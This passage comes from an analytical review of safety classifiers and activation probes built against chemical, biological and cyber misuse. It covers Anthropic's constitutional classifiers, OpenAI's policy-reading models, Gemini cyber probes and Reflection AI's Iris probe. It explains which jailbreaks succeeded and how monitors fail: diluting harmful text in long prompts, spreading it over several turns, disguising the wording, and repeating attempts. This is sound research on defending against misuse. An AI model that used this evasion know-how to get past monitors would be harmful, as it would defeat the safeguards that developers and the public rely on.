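The team turned the list into data by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to answer everything, to write requests in every category. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), both separately and in combination. For some versions, the team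 gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones.

The finished examples train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the reply token by token so the system can stop it partway. Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate generally rose with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers.

The list of allowed content is much longer than the list of forbidden content. It includes ordinary chemistry, ordinary requests about other things, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money. These harmful requests are on the allowed list because this classifier should detect chemical weapons and leave other wrongdoing to other safeguards.

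Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples written from the allowed list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful requests by letting the operator keep the threshold low. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more of the dangerous requests then fall below it.

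The model-generated harmless examples probably also help in a way the team did not test separately. Outside contractors supplied the fixed pool of harmless queries, while a language model wrote the harmful ones. A classifier trained on only those two sources could learn to flag any text that reads like Claude's. Harmless examples from the same model make that shortcut less useful.

Hard negatives can also be too close to the line between harmless and harmful, and they are useful only if someone can be confident that they are harmless. For the chemical-weapons version, the team left out the data from automated red teaming because its supposedly benign prompts resembled the forbidden categories so closely that they added noise.

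### Three versions and their tests

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues report over 3,000 hours of red teaming and a 0.38% increase in refusals, but the two figures are for different systems.

| | Red-teamed prototype | Retrained version | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons only |
| Main test of robustness | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Replay of a sample of those attacks | 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks |
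| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | About 1.7% | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program to test the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, preferably with a single "universal" jailbreak that worked on all ten. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with an unguarded model's answer. Participants obtained some harmful information, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail.

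The result is strong, but the prototype blocked 44% of all traffic. That made it unusable, and a classifier that blocks so much should be hard to get past. The team therefore retrained it and replayed a tenth of the red teamers' prompts. These prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 0.5% of the time against the prototype, and even less often against the retrained version. But the red teamers had aimed their prompts at the prototype, and they would have adapted to a new target.

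The chemical-weapons version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing use by 23.7%. Some of the test attacks used techniques absent from the training data. A 4.4% success rate is about one success in 23 attempts, which is not much of a barrier to someone with unlimited attempts, although no single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

On 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The effect on chemistry was larger. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and about 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

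In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons in a week-long demo. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the research, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. By the end, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, which no real attacker would have, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have patched them. Both points are fair, but participants still found a universal jailbreak within a week, after none had been found in the two-month bounty program.

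Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the bounty program had set universal jailbreaks as its goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues had a reason for the choice. They assume that a novice needs help with many steps in a row, and they illustrate the effect with a simple model. With full answers, the novice completes each step 95% of the time. With partial answers, the rate is 50%. Based on their best red teamer, they assume that a jailbreaker gets full answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest:

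success per step, unguarded = 0.95

success per step, guarded = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

guarded ÷ unguarded, over 50 steps = (0.77 ÷ 0.95)^50 ≈ 1/36,000

In their own simulations, the reduction was nearer 100,000-fold. They call the model illustrative, and it depends heavily on the steps being independent and equally hard. The ten red-team questions were not equally hard. Over 30 reports got at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did on the most resistant. A partial jailbreak may be enough for someone who already knows 49 of the 50 steps. Willison's objection therefore seems right for attackers with some training, though the universal standard is more reasonable for novices.

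### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes further attacks on Anthropic's 2025 design and three replacements for it. The main change is a single "exchange" classifier that reads each reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless by itself. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, the team screened exchanges with a small classifier first and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, the small classifier is a probe, the type of monitor that Google DeepMind also developed for Gemini. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide the outcome.

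In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic | Cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
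| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly costs far less, but its gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, but that ranking depends on a single jailbreak. If the final system were as robust as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 48%. Even if it were no better than the 2025 design, that chance would be about 12%. These figures treat jailbreaks as independent events. The team also changed four of the eight questions and the payment scheme along the way, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

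Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty program had not found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty program turns up no universal jailbreaks, it therefore seems to mean that they are hard to find, which is still valuable.

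Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations throughout December 2025 and recorded what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% in the 2025 study, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before any of the new techniques were added. At 0.05%, the system would block 500 queries in a million. If 20 of the million were harmful and it caught all of them, the other 480 blocked queries, or 96%, would be harmless.

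### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional safety classifier has to infer a policy from thousands of labeled examples, without being given the policy itself. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take the policy as input along with the text to be classified, reason about them in writing, and give a verdict. The operator changes what they flag by editing the policy.

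This design needs few hazardous examples because the model already knows a lot about the world. An operator can describe requests about a certain toxin, and the model can recognize them even in wording the operator never thought of. OpenAI did use labelled data to develop the approach, training an internal version called Safety Reasoner with rewards for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. But such labels teach a model how to apply a policy, and they need not come from the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the public models.

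OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because the test applies several policies to each text and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with ten it would be about 93%.

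The company also reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The larger model scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, which consists of real user queries to an open-source chatbot. Neither dataset was designed for weapons requests, and an F1 score does not measure how many harmful texts a model misses at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well the model detects rare, severe misuse, for which examples are hardest to get.

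OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than models working from a written policy, especially on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues found the same when they compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from instructions alone. The trained classifiers were smaller and cost less to run, yet they stopped more jailbreaks and caused fewer refusals. Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may follow a policy more closely.

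Sharma and colleagues got worse classifiers when they started from a model with safety training than from one without. They suspect that the concept of harm the model learned in safety training conflicted with the narrower definition in the constitution. A model that reads a policy could have the same problem, and flag a question about explosives under a policy that covers only chemical weapons.

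Reading a policy is also slow. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. For biology, it first runs small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content against the policy. Any request the classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. But the classifiers only have to recognize biology, and engineers can train them to do that with harmless examples.

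### What a written policy makes easier

The best argument for rules is that people can plan what they cover. A collection of past attacks contains only those that someone has tried and someone else has noticed. A specialist can read a constitution, see that it omits a step in making a weapon, and add a line before anyone asks about that step. Nobody can spot such a gap by reading a classifier's weights, and spotting it by reading a million training examples isn't much easier.

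Rules are also quick to change. When Fable 5 launched in 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this took several weeks and reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's own testing. Collecting and labeling real conversations for every exception would probably have taken longer. A policy reader could be updated even faster, since it needs no retraining.

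But Anthropic gave no detection rate for either version. It says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends, and is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. Without detection rates, outsiders can't check how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary.

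Classifiers on later models still raise false alarms. In the September 2026 system card (the safety document released with a model) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and that its classifiers will still block some benign uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

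Rewriting the policy may never remove all of these errors, because it can't close the intent gap. Anthropic addresses this by checking the person making the request. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

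### What nobody thought to write down

For a classifier built from written rules, a language model writes the training requests, working from categories that a few employees and advisers thought of. Real attackers may ask about something else or ask in a way that the model would never produce. This is the main objection to these classifiers, and varying the examples answers only part of it, since engineers choose the variations too.

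The objection has already proved correct for harmless requests in real traffic. The prototype's rules and examples led it to refuse nearly half of what ordinary people asked. This kind of failure is fairly easy to fix, because harmless traffic is plentiful and users complain. Sharma and colleagues describe repeatedly finding harmless topics that a classifier wrongly blocks, adding them to the constitution and retraining.

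Missed attacks are harder to find. The red-team results are good evidence that training on synthetic attacks carries over to attacks that people write, because a classifier that recognized only its generator's style would have been broken within hours. They also show that determined people find attacks that the generator did not produce. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, and they suggest training data closer to production traffic as a future improvement. When they tested their probes on about 7,000 human jailbreak attempts, they excluded red teamers whose work had been used in training, which implies that the training data included some human attacks. So Anthropic's rule-based classifiers now depend partly on collected attacks.

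Outside attacks can prompt quick fixes. In mid-2026, after a jailbreak technique had led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies to a known attack and doesn't show how often the classifier would detect a new one.

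The red teaming also barely tested the choice of topics. Participants could phrase their requests however they liked, but Anthropic chose the target questions, and for the prototype's bounty program it deliberately chose ones that were not information hazards in themselves. The results therefore concern disguised versions of subjects the company already had in mind. If Anthropic overlooked a danger when writing a constitution, it probably left that danger out of the red teamers' questions too.

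## Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind chose the subject of its tests, cyberattacks, in advance. Kramár and colleagues then varied the form of the prompts, testing monitors on very long prompts, conversations with several turns, and requests that another model had disguised. The most striking result was that one probe trained on short prompts did well on other short prompts but missed nearly nine in ten attacks placed inside very long ones. The team published its results in January 2026 and says the findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

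### One score from a million tokens

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini. The simplest one averages the scores of all the tokens. If a prompt has n tokens, of which k are harmful and score a, and the rest score b, then:

average = b + (k/n) × (a − b)

Suppose the harmful passage is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. In a 300-token prompt, the average score is 1, so the probe flags it. The long test prompts had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. At that length, the average score is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the harmful passage, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

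An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a shorter list of numbers, y_j, for token j. The score is then:

score = Σ e^(q·y_j) × (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

The vector v determines each token's score, and the vector q determines how much that score counts. Training sets both. A probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their outputs.

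Weighting reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the probe gives each harmful token in the example 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage carries 91% of the total weight in the 300-token prompt but 0.2% in the 900,000-token prompt. For the passage to carry half the weight in the long prompt, each harmful token would need about 9,000 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward such an extreme ratio.

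Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines the tokens. The design they selected moves a fixed-width window along the prompt, computes the weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. Harmless text outside the window can no longer dilute the score. But a long harmless prompt contains many windows, and one mistakenly high score is enough to flag it.

### Tests that differ from the training data

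Kramár and colleagues list only 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. A language model generated the multi-turn attacks, which start out harmless or ambiguous and later become malicious.

The ordinary harmless prompts included real chat and coding traffic. The team took the training traffic from one Google product and the test traffic from another so that the test would differ from the training data. It also set the flagging thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts, which look more like hacking.

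Two further sets contained hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks. One had short cybersecurity requests, such as a question about a famous past breach, and the other had synthetic conversations that seem to be heading towards an attack but never reach one. Experts chose both the short attacks and the short hard negatives, so results on these help to rule out the possibility that a probe is only distinguishing users' text from other text. The selected probe flagged 91% of these attacks and only 7% of these hard negatives.

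The team built the long prompts artificially by surrounding a short request with public code until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the attack version, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The team then found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks shared their underlying request with a training example, and removed them from the test. Otherwise, the probe would have looked much better at handling length than it was, because it had already been trained on about four fifths of the requests.

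The long test sets in this otherwise careful design include attacks and ordinary coding requests but no hard negatives, such as innocent questions about hacking. A probe that flagged every long prompt containing a question about hacking would therefore have scored very well on them.

### What each monitor missed

The table shows the percentage of attacks each monitor missed and the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts it wrongly flagged. The red-team column covers short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised.

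| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging probe | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, short training | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, long training added | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
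| Selected redesigned probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Single-highest-token probe | 8.35 | 0.0 | 2.70 | 3.94 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The standard attention probe and the redesigned one perform almost identically on short attacks, but only the redesigned one works on long attacks. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had no reason to prefer the redesigned probe and might have chosen the standard one. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar result when they tried their designs on public classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, where the training and test examples come from the same source. On those tasks, the standard attention probe did slightly better than the redesigned one, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against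 0.979.

Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the engineers had to build a system to move them in and out. The redesigned probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. Long prompts still helped a little, because the team used validation sets that included them to set the probe's threshold and pick the best of 100 training runs.

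The published rates for most of the monitors fit a test of 231 long attacks, so the redesigned probe's 3.03% is seven misses, and its true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%. The retrained attention probe's 1.34% is not a whole number of misses out of 231, so it probably comes from a slightly different set of prompts. The two rates are too close to rank the probes. The fall from 87.88% is far too large for sampling error or a slightly different set of prompts to explain.

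The single-highest-token probe shows why the columns for missed attacks can mislead on their own. It uses the highest-scoring token for each head instead of an average, which makes it very hard to get an attack past it. But it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless conversations that resembled attacks, so it would be about as usable in a product as Anthropic's first prototype.

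The redesign helped much less with the other two shifts. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of the red-team prompts, and the standard attention probe did about as badly on the red-team prompts. The harm in these prompts is spread over several turns or hidden in the wording, rather than buried under other text, and a better way of averaging cannot find a signal that no single window contains. Only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks, so the obvious next step would be to add more.

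Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to handle the range of prompts it will meet. Their results strongly support the need for a suitable architecture. Among typical training runs, the best design had less than half the overall error of the plain averaging probe, an improvement more than 13 times as large as the typical gain from picking a lucky run. There is less evidence for varied data, and it comes mostly from the attention probe that improved after training on long prompts. Encouragingly, that probe also missed fewer multi-turn and red-team attacks, even though the added data included neither.

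### Where the threshold sits

All of the probe figures depend on how the team weighted different kinds of error. The team chose each threshold to minimize a weighted sum of three rates: misses on an attack set (weight 5), false alarms on hard negatives (weight 2), and false alarms on ordinary prompts (weight 50). This is a reasonable way to reflect that nearly all traffic is harmless. An earlier draft gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the published appendix includes those results too.

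With the earlier weights, the selected probe flagged 0.21% of short harmless prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks, 10% of long ones and 70% of the red-team prompts. The earlier weights would produce about 5,000 fewer false alarms per million harmless prompts like those in the test. Whether that is worth missing twice as many short attacks depends on how many attacks the service receives, which the test does not measure.

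The ranking of the monitors also depends on the weights. With the earlier weights, the selected probe had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the final weights, Flash has the lowest error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the probe. The paper's text says that one of the redesigned probes outperforms every language model, but the main table contradicts this.

Flash did clearly better than the selected probe on multi-turn and red-team attacks, but it wrongly flagged twice as many short hard negatives (14% against 7%). A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 55% of long attacks, so prompted classifiers can also do badly on long inputs. The team also wrote eight alternative instructions for the prompted models, some with corrections for mistakes they had noticed. None beat the original on both missed attacks and false alarms, and each mostly exchanged one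 kind of error for the other. This suggests that editing the policy may not fix a classifier that works by reading it.

### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so using both can work better than using either alone. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt, and the operator sets two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. The language model classifies only the prompts that score in between.

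Kramár and colleagues found the best thresholds by starting with a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then working out which prompts the probe could take over while adding the fewest errors. Handing prompts to the probe sometimes reduces errors, because the probe is right on some prompts that the language model gets wrong. As a result, sending more prompts to the language model improves the combined system only up to a point, after which the error rate rises.

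The best combination of the probe and Flash sends Flash about 3% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 8% according to another. Either share would cut Flash's work by more than 90%. Google DeepMind's probe flags the clearest cases by itself, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's system passes everything suspicious to the next stage.

The savings are clear, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. The error bars of most combinations overlap, and the team drew the cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Combinations that used Flash also did better than those that used the larger, more expensive Pro at every cost level.

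A cascade does not help with attacks that the probe confidently rates as harmless, because they never reach the language model. An attacker can therefore evade the cascade with a disguise that lowers the probe's score far enough. The paper reports overall error rates for the cascades but not how many of the red-team prompts would have reached Flash.

### Written attacks and real attackers

The only real traffic in the tests was harmless, so the false-alarm rates are much closer to what Google would see in use than the detection rates are. The paper does not report how many real attacks the deployed probes have caught or missed.

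The red-team prompts are the closest the study comes to testing against an adversary. Rewording a request can make an attack harmless, so the team counted an attempt as successful only if it got past the monitor and the model's reply was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. Giving the attacking model up to ten turns, with feedback on what had failed, worked no better than making ten fresh attempts.

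That result is better evidence about the attacker than about the monitor, because people who want something learn from a refusal, and this model learned nothing useful. Repetition alone is still a serious threat. After the team had optimized the attacking model's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally hard, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time (1 − 0.74^10). Some requests are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 26%.

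The optimization's scoring was a bad proxy for attack success because it counted a missing reply as a successful attack. As a result, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model repeatedly rewrite them, started producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The team changed the scoring rule and reports that such surprises were common.

The long prompts are also artificial because people probably rarely paste a single request into a million tokens of unrelated code. Long inputs in real use are more likely to be sessions in which an AI agent has worked on one project for hours and the harmful part is connected to everything around it. Alfano and colleagues tested a related attention probe on agent sessions and found that detection also got worse as the preceding text grew, for language models as well as probes. They caution that the content of the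 sessions changed with length, so length may not be the only cause. Their training data included both recorded deployment sessions and synthetic ones, which allows a more direct comparison of the two.

Kramár and colleagues studied only cyberattacks, and looked only at users' messages, not Gemini's replies. Their misuse results come from the Gemini 2.5 generation, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026. A probe depends on one model's internal activations, so engineers have to train a new one for each generation. Training on about 3,000 short prompts takes little compute, but the new probe will have the same gaps as the prompts.

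Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that run while the model answers and on monitoring after launch. Since the January study, Google does not seem to have published a breakdown of a newer probe's errors by prompt type, so it is hard to know whether the high miss rates on multi-turn and disguised attacks have fallen.

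## Reflection AI's comparison of synthetic and deployment data

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on attacks that experts had selected or a language model had written, so their results can't show how learning from invented attacks weakens a monitor. Alfano and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They trained the same probe twice on about the same amount of labelled text, once on only synthetic conversations and once on a mixture that included deployment data. The two versions did almost equally well on synthetic conversations, but the one trained only on synthetic data caught far fewer harmful passages in deployment conversations. For cyber misuse, this seems to be the most direct public measurement of how much worse a monitor performs when trained only on synthetic data.

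### Three sources and one labeller

Reflection AI's monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations of the company's language model, Beam. The probe is tiny, with about 350,000 parameters. It scores every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a score can depend on what the user said much earlier.

Most of the training conversations are long records of AI agents at work, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. They come from three sources.

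| Source | Training conversations | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 17,212 | 2,145 |
| Deployment data | 27,994 | 3,277 |
| Vendor data | 7,181 | 860 |

The synthetic campaign came from automated red teaming against AI agents. The vendor data comes from Handshake and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan supplied agent sessions, and Handshake supplied mostly single requests with their replies. Reflection AI also did 1,000 hours of red teaming with Handshake, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

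A language model labelled all of this text. It divided each conversation into passages containing one request, action or explanation, then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each passage. If it was unsure of an answer, it could follow both branches, and it gave a label only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict. The full training set has 1.04 million labelled passages, 22% of them harmful. Labelling by passage lets the probe learn that a harmless refusal can follow a harmful request, which a single label for the whole conversation would hide.

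### What campaign-only training missed

For the main comparison, the campaign-only training set had 325,469 passages and the mixed set had 316,228. The similar sizes matter because the probe kept improving as the team added data, up to a million passages, so a larger mixed set might have performed better just because it was larger. The two sets may still differ in total length and in the share of harmful passages.

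Alfano and colleagues report a partial AUROC, which covers only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless passages. Let D be the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. A classifier that guesses flags harmful and harmless passages equally often, so its D is 5%. A perfect classifier's D is 100%. The partial AUROC, p, rescales D so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1:

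p = 0.5 + 0.5 × (D − 0.05) ÷ 0.95

Solving for D gives the average detection rate:

D = 0.05 + 0.95 × (2p − 1)

For a score of 0.698, D is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.396, or about 43%. The table gives the published scores, with D in brackets. The percentages are calculated from the published numbers and do not appear in the paper.

| Probe | Campaign tests, campaign-only training | Campaign tests, mixed training | Deployment and vendor tests, campaign-only training | Deployment and vendor tests, mixed training |
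|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.937 (88%) | 0.930 (87%) | 0.698 (43%) | 0.836 (69%) |
| Probe that scores each token separately | 0.905 (82%) | 0.896 (80%) | 0.647 (33%) | 0.774 (57%) |
| Attention probe | 0.854 (72%) | 0.814 (65%) | 0.625 (29%) | 0.713 (45%) |

On deployment and vendor conversations, mixed training raised the Iris probe's average detection by 26 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 28). On campaign conversations, it lowered detection by only about one point, even though the mixed set had text from other sources in place of some campaign passages, so many of those passages were apparently redundant. The attention probe lost more, about eight points, on campaign tests.

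Training on the mixture improved all three probes on the deployment and vendor tests, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the gains. The training data also mattered more than the probe's design. On these tests, the probe that scores each token separately did better when trained on the mixture than the Iris probe did when trained on the campaign alone (57% against 43%). In the Gemini study, a better design made probes work on very long prompts, but neither of the more elaborate designs here made up for the missing data.

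A company with only campaign data would have measured an average detection rate of 88% and had no reason to suspect that the rate could be as low as 43%. Both figures are higher than the company could expect at a strict threshold. The finished probe, which was trained on all the data, detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of wholly harmless conversations, and 65.0% at a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged about 1%. The paper does not give the campaign-only probe's detection rate at a fixed threshold, but that rate would presumably also fall as the threshold tightened.

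### Separating harder tests from unsuitable training

Not all of the drop from 88% to 43% should be attributed to synthetic training, because the mixed-trained probe also did worse on deployment and vendor conversations (69%) than on campaign ones (87%). Deployment and vendor conversations may be harder to classify whatever the training, or their labels may be less reliable. Comparing the two probes on the same test holds the conversations and labels constant, so the 26-point gain from mixed training is better evidence of the effect of training data than the 45-point drop.

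The difference in difficulty is still a problem for anyone who tests on synthetic data. The finished probe was not short of deployment examples, which made up more than half of its training conversations. The team set a strict threshold by allowing the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set, and a looser one by allowing 5%. It then tested the probe on whole conversations from each source, counting a conversation as flagged if any passage crossed the threshold.

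| Source | Harmful flagged, strict | Harmless flagged, strict | Harmful flagged, looser | Harmless flagged, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.75% | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.61% | 98.1% | 9.64% |

At the strict setting, the probe missed about one in 13 harmful conversations from the campaign but more than one in four from deployment. It also raised false alarms six times as often on deployment data, so moving the threshold could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If Reflection AI had trained on all the data but tested only on its campaign, it could have reported 92.1% detection with almost no false alarms, and both figures would have been much too optimistic for deployment.

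The probe detected Handshake's harmful conversations as easily as the campaign's, so the vendor results don't fit a simple division between artificial and real data. Handshake's may have been easy to detect because a single request leaves less room to hide the harm. The probe's false-alarm rates on vendor data are rough estimates, especially for Gray Swan, where the published rates imply that only about 57 test conversations were harmless.

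### Simulated tools did little damage

The campaign was also artificial in that a language model invented the results of the agent's commands in some conversations, while in others the commands ran on an isolated computer. Inventing results takes fewer resources, but the results can contradict earlier events in a long session. They could plausibly have caused the poor performance elsewhere.

Training on conversations with simulated tools seems to have done little harm. On conversations with real tools, a probe trained on simulated ones scored 0.012 lower than a probe trained on real ones (95% interval from 0.025 lower to 0.001 higher), a loss of about two percentage points of average detection. On conversations with simulated tools, the two probes' scores differed by less than 0.001.

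The team compared two other features of the campaign in the same way. Switching between direct requests and adversarial ones changed the score by less than 0.01 in either direction. The largest loss, 0.029, came from training on conversations generated with a DeepSeek model and testing on ones generated with Beam. The reverse caused no loss.

The gain from adding deployment and vendor data was 0.138, nearly five times that largest loss. A team that checked its synthetic data only by varying its own generator would have concluded that the data transferred well. That conclusion would have been right for the features it varied, but every test would have come from the same campaign.

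Alfano and colleagues do not identify what the campaign lacked. Real users may have asked about different subjects, phrased things differently, or mixed harmful requests with more ordinary work. Each of these differences would need a different fix, and generating more of the same conversations might not address any of them.

### Whose deployment?

The paper does not identify the system that the deployment data came from or its users, or explain how the conversations were chosen. The test set suggests that they are not a random sample of ordinary traffic, since 1,459 of its 3,277 deployment conversations (45%) contain at least one harmful passage. Either someone selected suspicious conversations, or the system had very unusual users, such as professional testers.

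The conversations may not have come from Beam either. Reflection AI released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), only weeks before the probe study, and it can't see what people ask when they run the downloaded model. The team could have used conversations with other models for training, since it can run any recorded text through Beam. In its own test of unnecessary refusals, Reflection AI used 100,000 ChatGPT prompts from WildChat as a proxy for deployment traffic, which would make sense if it had little ordinary traffic of its own.

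The selection of harmful conversations could bias the results in either direction. If an earlier filter found them, the set lacks the ones the filter missed, and the true detection rate on real misuse could be below 72.7%. If reviewers instead collected borderline cases, ordinary misuse might be easier to catch.

The main comparison also doesn't show how much deployment data helps on its own. The training mixture added deployment and vendor data together, and the published scores combine results on both. Deployment conversations make up 79% of the combined test, so deployment data probably accounts for much of the gain, but the vendor data must have contributed something.

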